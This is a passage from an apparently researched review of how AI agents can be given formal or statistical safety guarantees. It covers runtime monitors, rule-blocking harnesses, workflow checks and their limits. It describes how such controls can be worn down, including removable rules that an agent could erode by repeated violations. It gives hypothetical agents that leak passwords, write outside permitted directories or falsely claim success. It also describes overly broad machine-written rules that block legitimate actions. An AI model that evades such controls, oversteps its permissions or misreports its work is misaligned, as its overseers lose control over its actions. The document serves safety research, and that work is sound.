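This model has five states, but the number of states grows very quickly in real ones. If each of 20 files can be either changed or unchanged, there are 2^20, or about a million, combinations. With 300 files there are about 10^90. Some tools represent huge sets of states with compact formulas, which helps when the states follow a regular pattern. Longer specifications are also a problem because, for temporal logic in general, the worst-case time for synthesis is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Delgrange says synthesis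 is impractical in open-ended settings because of these two problems and because it needs an explicit, finite model.

The second problem, which more computing power would not remove, is that someone has to list the states and the possible results of each action in advance, but an open environment produces results that nobody listed. A website might add a login page, or the user in our model might be on holiday when the agent asks for access.

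### Specifications are easier for rules than for goals

Many useful rules for agents are easy to state formally. Barke and Murali list examples from research on agent reliability, including:

- The agent may delete a resource only if the session shows that the agent owns it.
- A subagent may hold no permissions that its parent lacked when it started the subagent.
- The agent may not use a permission after someone has revoked it.
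- The probability of reaching an unsafe state must be at most ε.

A complete specification is much harder to write. In another example from Barke and Murali, an agent must answer each email from a certain sender. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then replies still satisfies this rule, because the rule doesn't prohibit leaking passwords. Barke and Murali suggest allowing the agent only to read and answer emails, and treating any other action as a violation. This would catch the leak if it were a separate action, but not a password inside the reply, unless the specification also covered the reply's content.

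Whether a run obeys even a simple rule depends on how software records the run. Suppose no agent may acquire a resource twice without releasing it in between, and an agent holding a resource hands the work to a subagent. The run obeys the rule if the log records the parent's release before the subagent starts, but the same run breaks it if the log records the release after the subagent finishes.

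Some specifications also contain words that no fixed procedure can apply. Barke and Murali mention a cooking agent that must avoid rotten food, where a fallible model may have to judge what is rotten. A proof about such an agent is only as reliable as those judgements. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues more generally that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues also treat harm as hard to state formally. They and Young disagree less about the difficulty than about how useful a partial specification is. A specification can leave harm undefined if the user mainly wants to protect the files outside /workspace.

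### When the model is wrong

An inexact model can still support a proof. If every behaviour of the real environment is also possible in M, then whatever holds for all behaviours in M also holds in reality. Logicians call such a model a sound over-approximation. Our small state machine would be one if the directory never actually became read-only, because the machine allows for that problem as well as for normal operation.

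A model in which any command might delete any file is sound, but it allows so much that no useful policy can satisfy G ¬outside in it. The designer has to exclude enough possibilities to make a proof feasible without excluding any that occur.

Models with probabilities have a different problem, because small errors build up. Suppose that at each step, M's probability for any set of observations is wrong by at most ε. Over n steps, the probability of satisfying φ can then be wrong by as much as

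1 − (1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001 and 300 steps, this is about 26 percentage points, so a proof that the agent succeeds 99% of the time in M would guarantee a success rate of only about 73% on the real computer.

Agents can also learn M from experience, but the data may not cover the situations that matter. In an example from Delgrange, a warehouse robot trains mainly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut that appears to offer a higher reward. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until there is enough data. Existing estimates of a learned model's error often depend on the data coming from a fixed source or on the agent having already explored every state. Neither condition holds for an agent that keeps changing what it does.

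### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Even with a perfect M and φ, someone would still have to prove what π does. The synthesised controller is a table with three rows, whereas a language-model agent's policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on the entire context.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the standard problem. Given a network f, a set of inputs X and a property ψ, the verifier has to establish that

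ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X

For an image classifier, X might contain every version of a photo in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount, and ψ might require the label to stay the same. X contains far too many images to test them all.

Most verifiers calculate bounds on each layer's output from bounds on its input. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. The simplest method adds these bounds, which gives a range of −4 to 4 for y₁ + y₂. But y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, so the true range is −2 to 2. The calculated range is too wide because the method doesn't account for y₁ and y₂ depending on the same inputs, and such errors can grow rapidly from layer to layer.

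Loose bounds never lead to a false proof, but they often fail to show whether the property holds. The verifier can then split the problem into cases and calculate tighter bounds for each. In networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, each unit whose input could be positive or negative gives two cases, so 50 such units could give 2^50 combinations. Verification is NP-complete for these networks, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin add that the memory of graphics processors is often the limit in practice.

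A yearly competition measures what the tools can do. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winner solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track. The sizes of the networks matter more for agents:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Largest image classifier | 138 million | Changing some or all pixels slightly doesn't change the label |
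| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The same, for very small images |
| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence keep the same label |

The transformers are the most similar to language models, and their designers limited them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. The sentence classifier takes as input numbers that a separate language model produces from each sentence, and the proof does not cover that model. In other work, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports sound verification of transformers with up to 265,000 parameters, at about 54 seconds per sample. A language model with 200 billion parameters is about 750,000 times as large as the largest of these.

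Verifiers can also contain bugs. The organisers recorded incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. The winner had one such error, and the tool in fourth place had 94. The organisers hope that tools will eventually have to supply proofs that a separate program can check. Progress may speed up, though. One team built its tool in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, and it came second with 3,108 problems solved and no recorded errors.

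Language models are hard to verify both because they are large and because they have an enormous number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 contexts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier which can only query the model may need about as many queries as there are inputs. Verifying a model over a large set of contexts therefore requires some structure that lets the verifier check many contexts at once. *BlockCert* (2025), which aims at real language models and certifies extracted parts of transformers, explicitly states that it gives no formal guarantee for all inputs.

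Verifying a single context is feasible. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a model's answer to one prompt passes a fixed check. It keeps a tree of possible answers. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished answer and runs the model to get the probability of every possible next token. It checks each answer once it is finished. Suppose the finished answers that pass have a total probability of 0.62, those that fail have 0.08, and the unfinished ones have 0.30. The true probability of passing must then lie between 0.62 and 0.92, and further steps can only narrow that range.

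This works for models with up to 70 billion parameters and takes about two minutes per prompt. In one test, models completed C or C++ code, and a prompt counted as risky if the chance of an insecure completion was above 10%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the program proved that 155 of 300 prompts were risky and 25 were safe, and left 120 undecided.

The answers in these tests had at most 32 tokens, though, while a single file write by an agent may contain thousands, and the computation needed grows with length. Each bound also holds for only one prompt and one way of sampling. In our report example, the agent's context can include any text that a file or an error message might contain, so a bound for one context doesn't carry over to another.

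### What undecidability rules out

Some arguments against guarantees appeal to mathematical limits on what any program can decide. Suppose a checker could correctly decide, for every program, whether it ever changes a file outside /workspace. We could then take any program P and write a new program that runs P inside an isolated copy of the computer and, if P finishes, changes a file outside /workspace. The new program changes such a file exactly when P finishes, so the checker would tell us whether P finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

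Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs have or none do. This matters for agents because an agent with a shell can write and run any program. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites a proof by Jiang, Hahn, Zetzsche and Lin that softmax transformers, the usual kind, are themselves Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation given unlimited room to work.

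The theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, such as our three-row controller. It also doesn't apply to systems with a fixed, finite number of states, because a checker could in principle examine every state. A real language model with limited context and numerical precision is such a system, so the obstacle to verifying a single output is the number of cases to check rather than undecidability.

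A checker can also avoid the problem by sometimes answering "unknown". It would never approve a bad program, but it would reject some good ones, and developers could respond by writing programs that are easy to check. A checker can also test for a different property, one that a program can decide. Wadhwa and colleagues note that code security is undecidable in general, so they check completions against fixed patterns of insecure code instead.

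Young adds that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness is a weaker obstacle than undecidability. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet the competition's winner solved 94% of the problems in the main track, which the participants had helped to choose.

### What clean test runs can show

Testing needs neither a model of the environment nor access to the network, and it can still support a precise claim. Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

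p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. The bound is 1% after 300 clean runs and 0.1% after 3,000. Even at 0.1%, a company that uses the agent 10,000 times a day could have ten failures a day.

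One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If developers then fix the agent, they have to start counting again, because the old runs tested a different agent. The same applies when a provider updates the model.

The runs also have to be independent samples of the work the agent will do. Running ten tasks 30 times each gives 300 results, but those results can't support a 1% bound for tasks in general. Someone also has to notice the failures, and a test that only checks for report.md would miss a file deleted elsewhere.

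The most serious limit is that the bound applies only to the conditions tested, and an attacker will deliberately look for different ones. Three hundred clean runs with a writable directory provide almost no evidence about runs with a read-only one. Even GPT-5.5 did clearly worse once Singh and colleagues broke an assumption behind its usual strategy. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a million miles without an accident supports a claim about a self-driving car only in similar driving conditions.

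Wadhwa and colleagues combine testing with proof. They drew 300 prompts at random from a collection of requests paired with adversarial system prompts, and calculated sound bounds for each. For each of the five models, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection's privacy prompts had more than a 10% chance of making the model leak an email address. The uncertainty comes from generalizing from 300 prompts to the whole collection, since the bounds for each prompt are certain.

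### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Delgrange argues for pursuing guarantees because rewards are an unreliable way to express what people want, and because deep learning loses the guarantees of simpler methods. Training an agent first and verifying it later is also fragile when the agent and its goals keep changing. Delgrange therefore proposes agents that learn a model of their environment in a form a verifier can analyse, with verification continuing as they learn. Language models would draft specifications and models for the verifier to check.

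Dalrymple and colleagues propose such guarantees for AI systems in general, including those whose mistakes could be catastrophic. They compare this goal to bridge-building, where engineers use calculations to check that a design is safe instead of relying on trial and error.

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The verification addressed bugs in the code, but did not guarantee a safe landing or rule out a faulty transistor. Dickson reports that Mars missions have failed about half the time and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the chance of failure only from about 50% to 40%. Dickson also regards engineers' calculations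 for bridges as estimates, not guarantees.

Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effect on a human body over years. An advanced 2022 simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even an accurate simulation would need measurements of the body's starting state that nobody can make.

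A commenter on Dickson's post objects that the proposals are narrower than this. For example, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens would not have to simulate a body. Such a guarantee is much more plausible, since the machine could compare each order with a list, but it would protect people from less, because a newly designed pathogen would not be on the list.

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the approach shifts the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into identifying threats directly. Delgrange's idea of continually measuring the model's error partly answers the doubt about the world model, but it is still a proposal.

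*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later post by a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers both critics. It argues partly that the approach is meant for systems that may be too dangerous to interact with directly because they could exploit human psychology. One commenter asks how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and what share of valuable work would remain if people used such systems only for tasks they could verify. Another dismisses the idea of useful sound approximations altogether, while a third thinks the approach could still improve software security.

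The critics seem right about specifications that mention harm to people, since no one has a model of people that would support a proof. They also have a fair point about the lack of examples. Dickson notes that a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a great deal of money, yet nobody has one. Their argument is weaker for digital systems, because people design the rules of a file system and can choose rules that are easy to model. G ¬outside is a statement about those rules, so proving it doesn't require a theory of biology or psychology, though it could still fail because of a hardware fault or an administrator's mistake.

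### People and ordinary software also lack proofs

Employers hire people without a proof that they will behave correctly, and most software has no such proof either, so demanding one from agents might seem unfair.

People offer kinds of assurance other than formal guarantees. They have track records and can lose their jobs, and colleagues often make different mistakes from one another. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so an error message that misleads one copy may mislead many others. But developers can run an agent through thousands of tests before anyone relies on it, which isn't possible with a new employee.

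Ordinary software is a closer comparison, but Barke and Murali identify three assumptions behind its analysis that fail for agents. A program is usually fixed before it runs, whereas an agent may rewrite its plans, its memory and even code it will later use. The terms in a software specification have definite meanings, but an agent's rules may use words such as "rotten" that do not. A program's run usually has one natural description, while two reasonable logs of the same agent run can lead to different conclusions about whether the agent broke a rule.

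Barke and Murali point out that operating systems switch between tasks in an unpredictable order, but programmers still get predictable behaviour because strict rules limit what the switching can do. Randomness is therefore not the main difference between operating systems and agents.

Pilots and payroll programs can be reliable without any proof, which weakens the reliability part of Delgrange's claim that agents lack the formal backbone "needed for correctness and long-term reliability". An agent could earn the same kind of trust through a long record on similar work. A proof becomes necessary when a user needs to know that an agent won't delete the database even in a situation no one has tested.

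## Guarantees that can be built around an agent

A user can protect a database without proving anything about the language model. The model's output has no effect until the harness carries it out, so a program between the two can refuse a forbidden command whatever the model writes. Unlike the model, such a program can be small enough to verify.

### Rules that block actions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The trigger is an event, such as an action the agent is about to take, a change in the environment or the end of the task. When the event occurs, a program checks the condition. If the condition is true, the harness stops the agent, asks the user for approval, runs a preset action, or tells the language model which rule it was about to break so that it can choose again.

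In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user to confirm.

For our report example, a rule against changes outside /workspace could look like this:

```
rule @stay_in_workspace
trigger
    before_action
check
    changes_file_outside_workspace
enforce
    stop
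end
```

The harness checks the condition before running each command. If the condition is always accurate and the agent can act only through the harness, G ¬outside holds on every trajectory, because an action that would violate it never runs. The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so it still holds if an attacker has put misleading text in the context.

The condition is hard to make accurate. The command `cp report.md /tmp` clearly changes something outside /workspace, but `python build.py` might or might not, and no program can decide this for every script. Blocking every command that can't be analysed would also block a lot of useful work. It is better to run the agent in a sandbox where /workspace is the only writable directory. The operating system then checks each write as it happens and doesn't have to predict what a script will do. This guarantee depends on the sandbox having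 no bugs, and it doesn't cover changes the agent makes by other means, such as sending an email.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code for 422 of them. The paper reports that AgentSpec's rules flagged more than 90% of these programs, but its table shows 333, or 79%. The higher figure fits the table if you exclude two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless.

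With the rules in place, a simulated household robot completed none of the hazardous tasks, down from as many as 79% in some categories. Its success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also led a self-driving system to obey the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law or got stuck. Checking a rule's condition took only a few milliseconds for the coding agent and the robot.

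These results show that short rules can cover many known hazards. One rule about pouring liquids covered 96 of the robot's 250 hazardous tasks. But the researchers wrote the rules for the same kinds of risk they tested, so the results provide less evidence about hazards nobody has thought of.

### Why blocking an action doesn't finish the task

The rule for /workspace guarantees only half of the specification φ from the previous section. An agent that does nothing satisfies G ¬outside, but the user still has no report. If /workspace becomes read-only, the rule stops the agent from saving a copy in /tmp, but it can't make the directory writable.

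Logicians call G ¬outside a safety property, meaning that it rules something out. Any run that violates it does so at a definite moment, so a program that can refuse actions can block the violating action just before it happens. F saved is a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually. Refusing actions can't make that happen, because the agent has to take the right action and the environment has to let it succeed.

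A rule can still prevent a false announcement of success. AgentSpec can trigger a rule when the task ends, so the rule could check whether /workspace/report.md exists and alert the user if it doesn't. The rule could also test the file's length or headings, but a program can't easily test whether the report is good.

Stopping an agent isn't always safe, either. Stopping it halfway through renaming 500 files leaves the folder in a state nobody intended. Similarly, a safety rule that makes a car brake suddenly in traffic may cause an accident.

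### Learning rules from failed runs

Writing rules by hand takes time, and Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, give part of this job to a second language model. One model, the actor, chooses the actions. The other, the critic, reads finished runs and proposes rules in temporal logic of the form

G (condition → X permitted)

where X means "at the next step" and "permitted" states that the agent must or must not take a certain action. In the building game Minecraft, for example, one rule forbids an agent that already has a wooden pickaxe from making another. A separate program checks each action against the rules before it runs. If the action breaks a rule, the program names the rule and the actor has to choose again.

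On 100 simulated household tasks, LogicGuard raised the completion rate from 47% to 72%. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, because the critic worked on the failed tasks for up to two rounds and the paper doesn't compare this with simply retrying them. In Minecraft, the share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%. The agent found a diamond in all five runs, up from four of five, and needed about a fifth fewer actions.

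LogicGuard guarantees that each action obeys the current rules, as long as the program correctly recognises when their conditions hold. The rules can refer only to a fixed list of true-or-false statements about the environment, which makes some goals awkward to express. For example, if each of four boxes must contain one of four plates, there are 24 correct arrangements, and Gokhale and colleagues found that a formula covering all of them was too complex for the critic.

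LogicGuard also removes a rule if the actor tries to break it too many times, on the assumption that the rule was too strict. This is sensible for a rule about pickaxes. But if the rule protecting files outside /workspace worked the same way, an agent could remove it by repeatedly trying to save in /tmp, so developers would have to make such rules permanent.

### Estimating the risk of what comes next

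A rule that checks one action at a time may trigger too late when danger builds up over several harmless steps. For example, a household robot might turn on the stove and then go to fetch a package from the porch. Neither action is dangerous by itself, but the robot may not get back to the stove in time.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates this kind of risk from recorded runs. It describes each situation with a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false values is a state. It then counts how often the agent moves from each state to each of the others, which gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. It uses this model to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and the monitor intervenes when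 this probability falls below a threshold θ.

Here is how this could work in our report example, with invented numbers. After a failed write, the agent asks the user 40% of the time, which ends the run safely. It retries and fails again 40% of the time, and it saves the report elsewhere 20% of the time. If x is the chance that it eventually saves the report elsewhere, then

x = 0.2 + 0.4x

so x = 1/3, and the chance of staying safe is 67%. With θ = 0.7, the monitor would step in immediately after the failed write, before the agent had proposed anything forbidden.

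The researchers tested the monitor on a household agent that used GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or sent the model a warning about the risk and let the agent continue.

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
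| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, almost nine out of ten runs avoided an unsafe outcome but didn't finish the task. Warning the model instead of stopping it preserved most of the agent's usefulness, but left more than five times as many unsafe runs at the same threshold.

The monitor was also tested on a self-driving system. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds before the violation. At θ = 0.7 its earliest warning came 38.7 seconds before the violation, but it also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

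With enough recorded runs, the method can guarantee with 95% confidence that its estimate of the risk is within 0.1 of the true value. For the household tasks, this would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs per task, but *ProbGuard* used 30. The reductions in the table are therefore experimental results without that guarantee.

The guarantee also assumes that the Markov chain describes the agent well. A language model responds to its whole context, so an agent that has failed five times may behave differently from one that has failed once, even if the monitor assigns both to the same state. More data wouldn't correct this error, but using more detailed states might.

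### Checking the workflow before deployment

Many developers set the order of an agent's work themselves instead of leaving it to the language model. They arrange the work in a graph, where each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool or a human approval, and the links show which steps can follow it. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph from the agent's code and checks it before the agent runs.

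One check looks for paths that avoid human approval. It deletes every approval step from the graph and searches from the start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, such as one that deletes accounts, the program prints the path. The search covers every path, including those that no test has taken. Agentproof can also combine the graph with a temporal rule, such as "a human must review every drafted email", and search for paths that break the rule. Its structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

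Xavier and colleagues tried it on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate mistakes. Five had structural faults. In one, the agent drafted replies to normal-priority emails, but the drafting step wasn't linked to the sending step, so the replies would never go out. Ten workflows had no human approval step, though some were low-risk and may not have needed one. Because the researchers planted faults, these figures don't measure how common such mistakes are in practice.

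The guarantee covers the order of the steps, as long as the harness follows the extracted graph and nothing changes the graph during the run. It doesn't cover what the model writes or which arguments it passes to a tool. The extraction can also go wrong. In workflows built with the LangGraph framework, Agentproof recognises an approval step by the word "human" in its name, so it would miss one called "manager_signoff".

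This kind of check would reveal little about a coding agent like Codex, because its graph is mostly a loop between the model and a shell, and the shell can do almost anything.

### Checking a plan before it runs

A verifier can also check the particular plan that a language model proposes. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* describes a framework in which the language model suggests a plan and an outside program tests it against a formal model of the environment. If the plan fails, the language model can revise it for another test, but nothing runs until a plan passes.

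For example, suppose the language model proposes the plan "write the report" in the five-state model from the previous section. The verifier rejects it because the directory might become read-only before the report is written. The language model next proposes "write the report, and if that fails, ask for access and write it again". The verifier accepts this plan because every possible sequence of events in the five-state model ends with a saved report.

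The verifier's guarantee applies to any plan that passes, however unreliable the language model is. The paper argues that this approach keeps the soundness of traditional planners while avoiding some of their limits on what they can express and how far they can search. But the language model may never propose a plan that passes, and a plan that does pass can still fail in reality if the formal model is wrong.

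### Testing reusable rules for their worst case

A plan that passes its checks for one environment may be useless in another. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) have a language model write general rules that a robot can use in many environments. The robot then runs without the language model. Its policy is a list of at most a few dozen rules, so there is no need to verify a huge neural network.

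In the main test, a simulated robot has to visit three goals on a grid, in order, while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and slips 15% of the time to each side. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8, visit the goals in the right order with the same probability, and avoid the obstacle on the way to each goal with probability at least 0.7.

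The method works as follows:

1. When the robot receives a new map, a program builds an exact model of it, including the probabilities of slipping.
2. PRISM, a model checker, tests the robot's current rule list on this model. If the list meets every requirement, the robot uses it. If not, PRISM tests the other lists in a library.
3. If none of them passes, a language model writes a new list. Its prompt contains the new map, three smaller maps, the requirements and a vocabulary of features, such as whether a move brings the robot closer to its goal or is "risky" because the robot might slip into the obstacle's path. The rules may not contain any number except 0 and 1, which makes it harder to memorise particular positions.
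4. PRISM calculates the worst case for each requirement. A rule may allow several moves, so PRISM assumes the robot always chooses the least favourable one.
5. If the list fails, the language model receives the results, some of the positions where runs go wrong, and the rules responsible. It then writes a revised list.
6. This repeats for up to seven rounds in each of several independent attempts. A program then tries small edits to the best lists, such as deleting a rule or swapping two of them, and selects one.
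7. PRISM tests the selected list on the new map. If it passes, the robot uses it and the library keeps it. Otherwise the system postpones the run.

In symbols, a rule list R passes a requirement that an event ψ should have a probability of at least c if

min P(ψ | σ) ≥ c, taken over every way σ of choosing among the moves that R allows

In one round, this minimum was only 0.187 for avoiding the obstacle, when 0.7 was required. The feedback identified a rule that allowed moves with a 15% risk of collision, and the language model added "not risky" to the rule's condition. In another example, a stored list reached 0.793 on a new map, just short of the required 0.8, and a newly written list passed with 0.822.

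The researchers tested the lists on two sets of new maps, most of them larger than those used to write the rules. Lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on 91% and 89% of these maps, while the best alternative, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, passed on 77% and 60%. The model's first drafts passed on 76% and 43%, so checking and revision improved the lists considerably.

Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, and generating a new one took 808. Synthesising a controller for a single map took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored list. Generating a new list was therefore faster than synthesising a controller for each map only if the robot could reuse the list on about three maps of 14 by 14 squares or nine of 10 by 10.

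The method worked less well on Pac-Man, where the probability of being caught had to be at most 0.56. None of the lists passed for long games. At 50 steps, even the best possible strategy would have kept the probability only 0.009 below this limit.

A list that passes is only as safe as the requirements, which allow the robot to hit the obstacle up to 30% of the time on the way to each goal. The guarantee also assumes that the model of the map is exact, and Arya and colleagues had to write the vocabulary by hand for each domain. An agent following a fixed list of rules can't interpret an unfamiliar error message, so the method suits narrow, repeated jobs better than open-ended computer work.

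### Asking for help often enough

Even when no model of the environment is available, an agent can reach a chosen success rate by asking a person for help whenever its uncertainty passes a threshold. That threshold is hard to set because a language model's confidence can be badly wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a robot-control system that sets the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a guarantee.

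Suppose someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model lists up to four possible actions, and KnowNo adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model then scores each option from 0 to 1.

To decide which options are plausible, the researchers first collect 400 example tasks with known correct answers. For each example i, they calculate

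κ_i = 1 − score of the correct option

A high κ_i means the model gave the right answer a low score. For a target success rate of 85%, q is the 341st smallest of these values, because 0.85 · 401 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. On a new task, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q. If only one option remains, the robot does it, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

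For example, if q is 0.8, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, it asks. If they score 0.90 and 0.05, it uses the plastic bowl without asking.

The guarantee assumes that the new task comes from the same source as the 400 examples. Its κ is then equally likely to have any rank among the 401 values, so the chance that it is no larger than q is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. In that case, the robot has kept the correct option, so it either acts correctly or gives the person the chance to choose correctly. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cutoff so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for a fixed set of examples. For tasks with several steps, they use the lowest score that any correct step received, which extends the guarantee to the whole task.

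The guarantee still holds with a poor language model, but the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot needed help on 67% of tasks with Google's PaLM 2 and on 86% with GPT-3.5.

A real robot arm sorting toy food according to a person's preferences completed 74% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%, but it asked for help in 92% of them. Without help it completed 38%. In the kitchen test, the robot with PaLM 2 chose the right action 87% of the time but completed 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out the action. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the actions it chooses and that people answer its questions correctly.

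Like the bound from clean test runs, this guarantee holds only if future tasks resemble the examples. It also covers only the average success rate, not the rate for each kind of task. With a target of 85%, all the failures could occur on the 15% of tasks where mistakes are most serious.

### Proving that the agent's software is correct

When an agent writes software, a user can ask for a proof about the software rather than about the agent. The agent writes both the program and the proof, and a proof checker verifies every step.

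Verification used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification in a project that translated material between two languages for machine-checked proofs. People specified once what counts as a correct translation, and machines could then check each translation without further human work.

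These proofs cover what the agent produces, but not what it does while producing it. An agent could delete an unrelated file while writing a proof, and the proof would still be valid. In our report example, an agent could write a script for saving reports and prove that the script never changes anything outside /workspace. The user could then run the script without trusting the agent that wrote it, but would still need a sandbox to control what the agent did while writing it.

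### How the methods compare

The table shows what a user gets from each method and has to assume in return.

| Method | When it checks | What it can guarantee | Main assumptions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Before an action or at another chosen event | A forbidden action never runs | The conditions are accurate and the agent can act only through the harness | Whether the agent finishes the task |
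| LogicGuard | Before each action | Each action obeys the current rules | The program recognises correctly when a rule applies | Whether the learned rules are good ones |
| ProbGuard | During the run | The estimated risk is close to the true risk | There are enough recorded runs, and a Markov chain describes the agent | Whether a particular run stays safe |
| Agentproof | Before deployment | Every path through the workflow obeys the policy | The harness follows the extracted graph | What the model writes and what the tools do |
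| LLM-Modulo | Before the plan runs | An accepted plan works in the formal model | The formal model matches the environment | Whether the language model finds a plan |
| Model-checked rules | Before each run | Success has at least a stated probability | The model of the environment is exact | Whether any list passes |
| KnowNo | Before each step | The average success rate reaches a target | Tasks resemble the examples, people answer correctly and the robot can carry out its choices | Unfamiliar tasks |
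| Proofs about software | After the agent writes the software | The software has the proved property | The property is the right one and the proof checker works | What the agent did while writing it |

Developers can combine these methods. For example, an agent could work in a sandbox, ask for help when uncertain, and prove a property of the script it delivers, but each guarantee would cover only part of the job.

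### What if a language model writes the rules?

Several of these methods use language models to write the rules, plans or proofs. Because language models make mistakes, using one to make another reliable may seem circular.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense when producing a proof, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately. The same reasoning applies to LLM-Modulo's plans and to the rule lists that PRISM tests. Many of Claude Haiku's first drafts of these lists failed, but the robot uses a list only after it has passed.

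A checker takes its specification as given, so it can enforce a flawed rule perfectly and still produce the wrong result. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, the rules flagged 87% of a coding agent's risky programs. For a household robot, 96% of the actions the rules blocked were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. One rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Another rule, meant to slow a car in rain or fog, applied only in the fast lane.

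A similar problem arises when a language model has to judge whether a rule applies. Barke and Murali describe checking conditions written in ordinary language either by asking a language model to judge each run or by having it write a program that tests the condition. The program may be wrong too, but people can read it and try it on known cases before they rely on it.

People also write bad specifications. One of Agentproof's example policies, labelled "deploy approval", is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. The formula requires approval after deployment, so it accepts a workflow that releases software before anyone has approved it. A person wrote this policy to reflect a change-control standard, which presumably requires approval first.

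The risk is smaller when the specification is simple and reusable. "No memory errors" means much the same for every library, so a mistake in it is more likely to be noticed than a mistake in a rule for one robot. It also helps if rules written by a language model can only add restrictions to those written by people. A bad rule might then stop the agent from finishing its report, but it couldn't allow the agent to write outside /workspace. This protection is weaker where refusing to act is itself dangerous. For example, one of o1's rules made the car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres.
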